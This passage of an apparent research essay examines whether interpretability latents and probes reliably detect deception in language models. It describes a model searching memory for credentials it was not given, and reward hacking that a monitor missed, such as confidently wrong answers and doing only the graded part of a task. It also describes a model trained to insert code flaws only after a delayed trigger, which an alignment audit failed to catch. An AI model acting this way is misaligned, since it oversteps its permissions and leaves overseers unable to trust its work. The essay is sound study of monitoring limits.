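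Trained probes give stronger evidence that dictionaries preserve information about deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes on the activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes on SAE latents from one of its layers. The probes on latents had similar or slightly lower average scores on most datasets, although some did better in a setting where signs of deception overlap with other safety-related signals. A probe can combine many latents, so the probes could get these scores even if every latent that a person would label "deception" had poor recall. The result also applies only to the kinds of lies in the datasets.

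Smith and colleagues had prompts labelled for harmful intent, but single latents still detected it poorly. Labels for deception are harder to obtain, and neither kind of test can include a motive that has no labels.

### Replies in defence of latents

A latent can be useful without proving that deception is absent. Low recall matters much less when the latent fires than when it doesn't. With the same 10% prior and 1% false alarm rate, a firing raises the probability of deception to 91% if recall is 0.95 and to 87% if it is 0.6. If the latent doesn't fire, the probability falls to 0.6% with recall of 0.95 but only to 4.3% with recall of 0.6, which is more than seven times as high.

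This is a good reason to use latents to search for problems, but it depends on the false alarm rate. If only one input in a thousand is deceptive, and a latent has a recall of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 1%, only about 6% of the inputs it flags are deceptive. People or other models then have to examine the flagged cases, as they did for Mythos Preview.

Even when a latent fires, its effect on the model's behavior can be unclear. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for credentials it hadn't been given, and a latent for unsafe code fired. When Anthropic strengthened that latent, the model often refused to continue and said the task was unsafe. When Anthropic suppressed it, the model also stopped searching for credentials, but pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. The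 firing therefore showed that the model represented a risk, but not whether this made the action more or less likely.

Other methods can also cover the gaps. Suppose that a probe, like the latents, has a recall of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 1%, and that its misses are independent of theirs. If neither method flags deception, the probability of deception falls to 1.8%, compared with 4.3% when using either one alone. Adding a probe is especially helpful for misses caused by absorption, because it reads the activation directly. But a probe trained on the wrong examples may miss the same unfamiliar kinds of deception as the latents.

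Much of Anthropic's own argument rests on behavioural tests, which don't depend on the dictionary. Its *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) relies on monitored use of the model inside the company, investigations with simulated users, and tests in which researchers suppress the model's representation of being evaluated. Anthropic regards internal use as its main protection against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

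Developers could also measure and publish recall on known cases. Anthropic already does this for the system that monitors its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It ran a key part of the system on realistic examples of reward hacking, and that part detected about 90% of them often enough for them to count as a severe problem. The misses included a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it, and some cases in which the model did only the part of a task that would be graded. These descriptions are at least as useful as the percentage, because they show kinds of behaviour that the monitor may miss repeatedly.

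The 90% figure applies to that monitoring system and can't be transferred to latents, but Anthropic could publish similar figures for them. It already writes contrasting examples to find latents for deception, and it could hold some out to test how often those latents fire. A useful report would state the threshold, the false alarm rate and the recall for each kind of deception, and would check the missed cases for absorption. It would be much more informative than explained variance, though it would not establish recall for motives nobody has thought to test.

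Even with perfect recall, a latent could fail to reveal a harmful motive that affects a model's behaviour only in rare situations. Anthropic distinguishes *coherent* misalignment, which influences most of a model's actions, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only on some inputs. As a rough measure of coherence, it suggests the share of possible inputs on which misaligned computations would be found "if we had perfect interpretability". A latent that detected every such computation would still, correctly, be inactive on all other inputs.

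In one exercise, for example, Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had been used several times with the same external memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem, although all of the company's earlier exercises of this kind had succeeded. A separate monitoring system detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred. If the audit never reproduced the right conditions, even a perfect deception latent could have stayed inactive throughout. Ruling out such a motive depends on which situations the developer tests, as well as on the latents' recall in each one.
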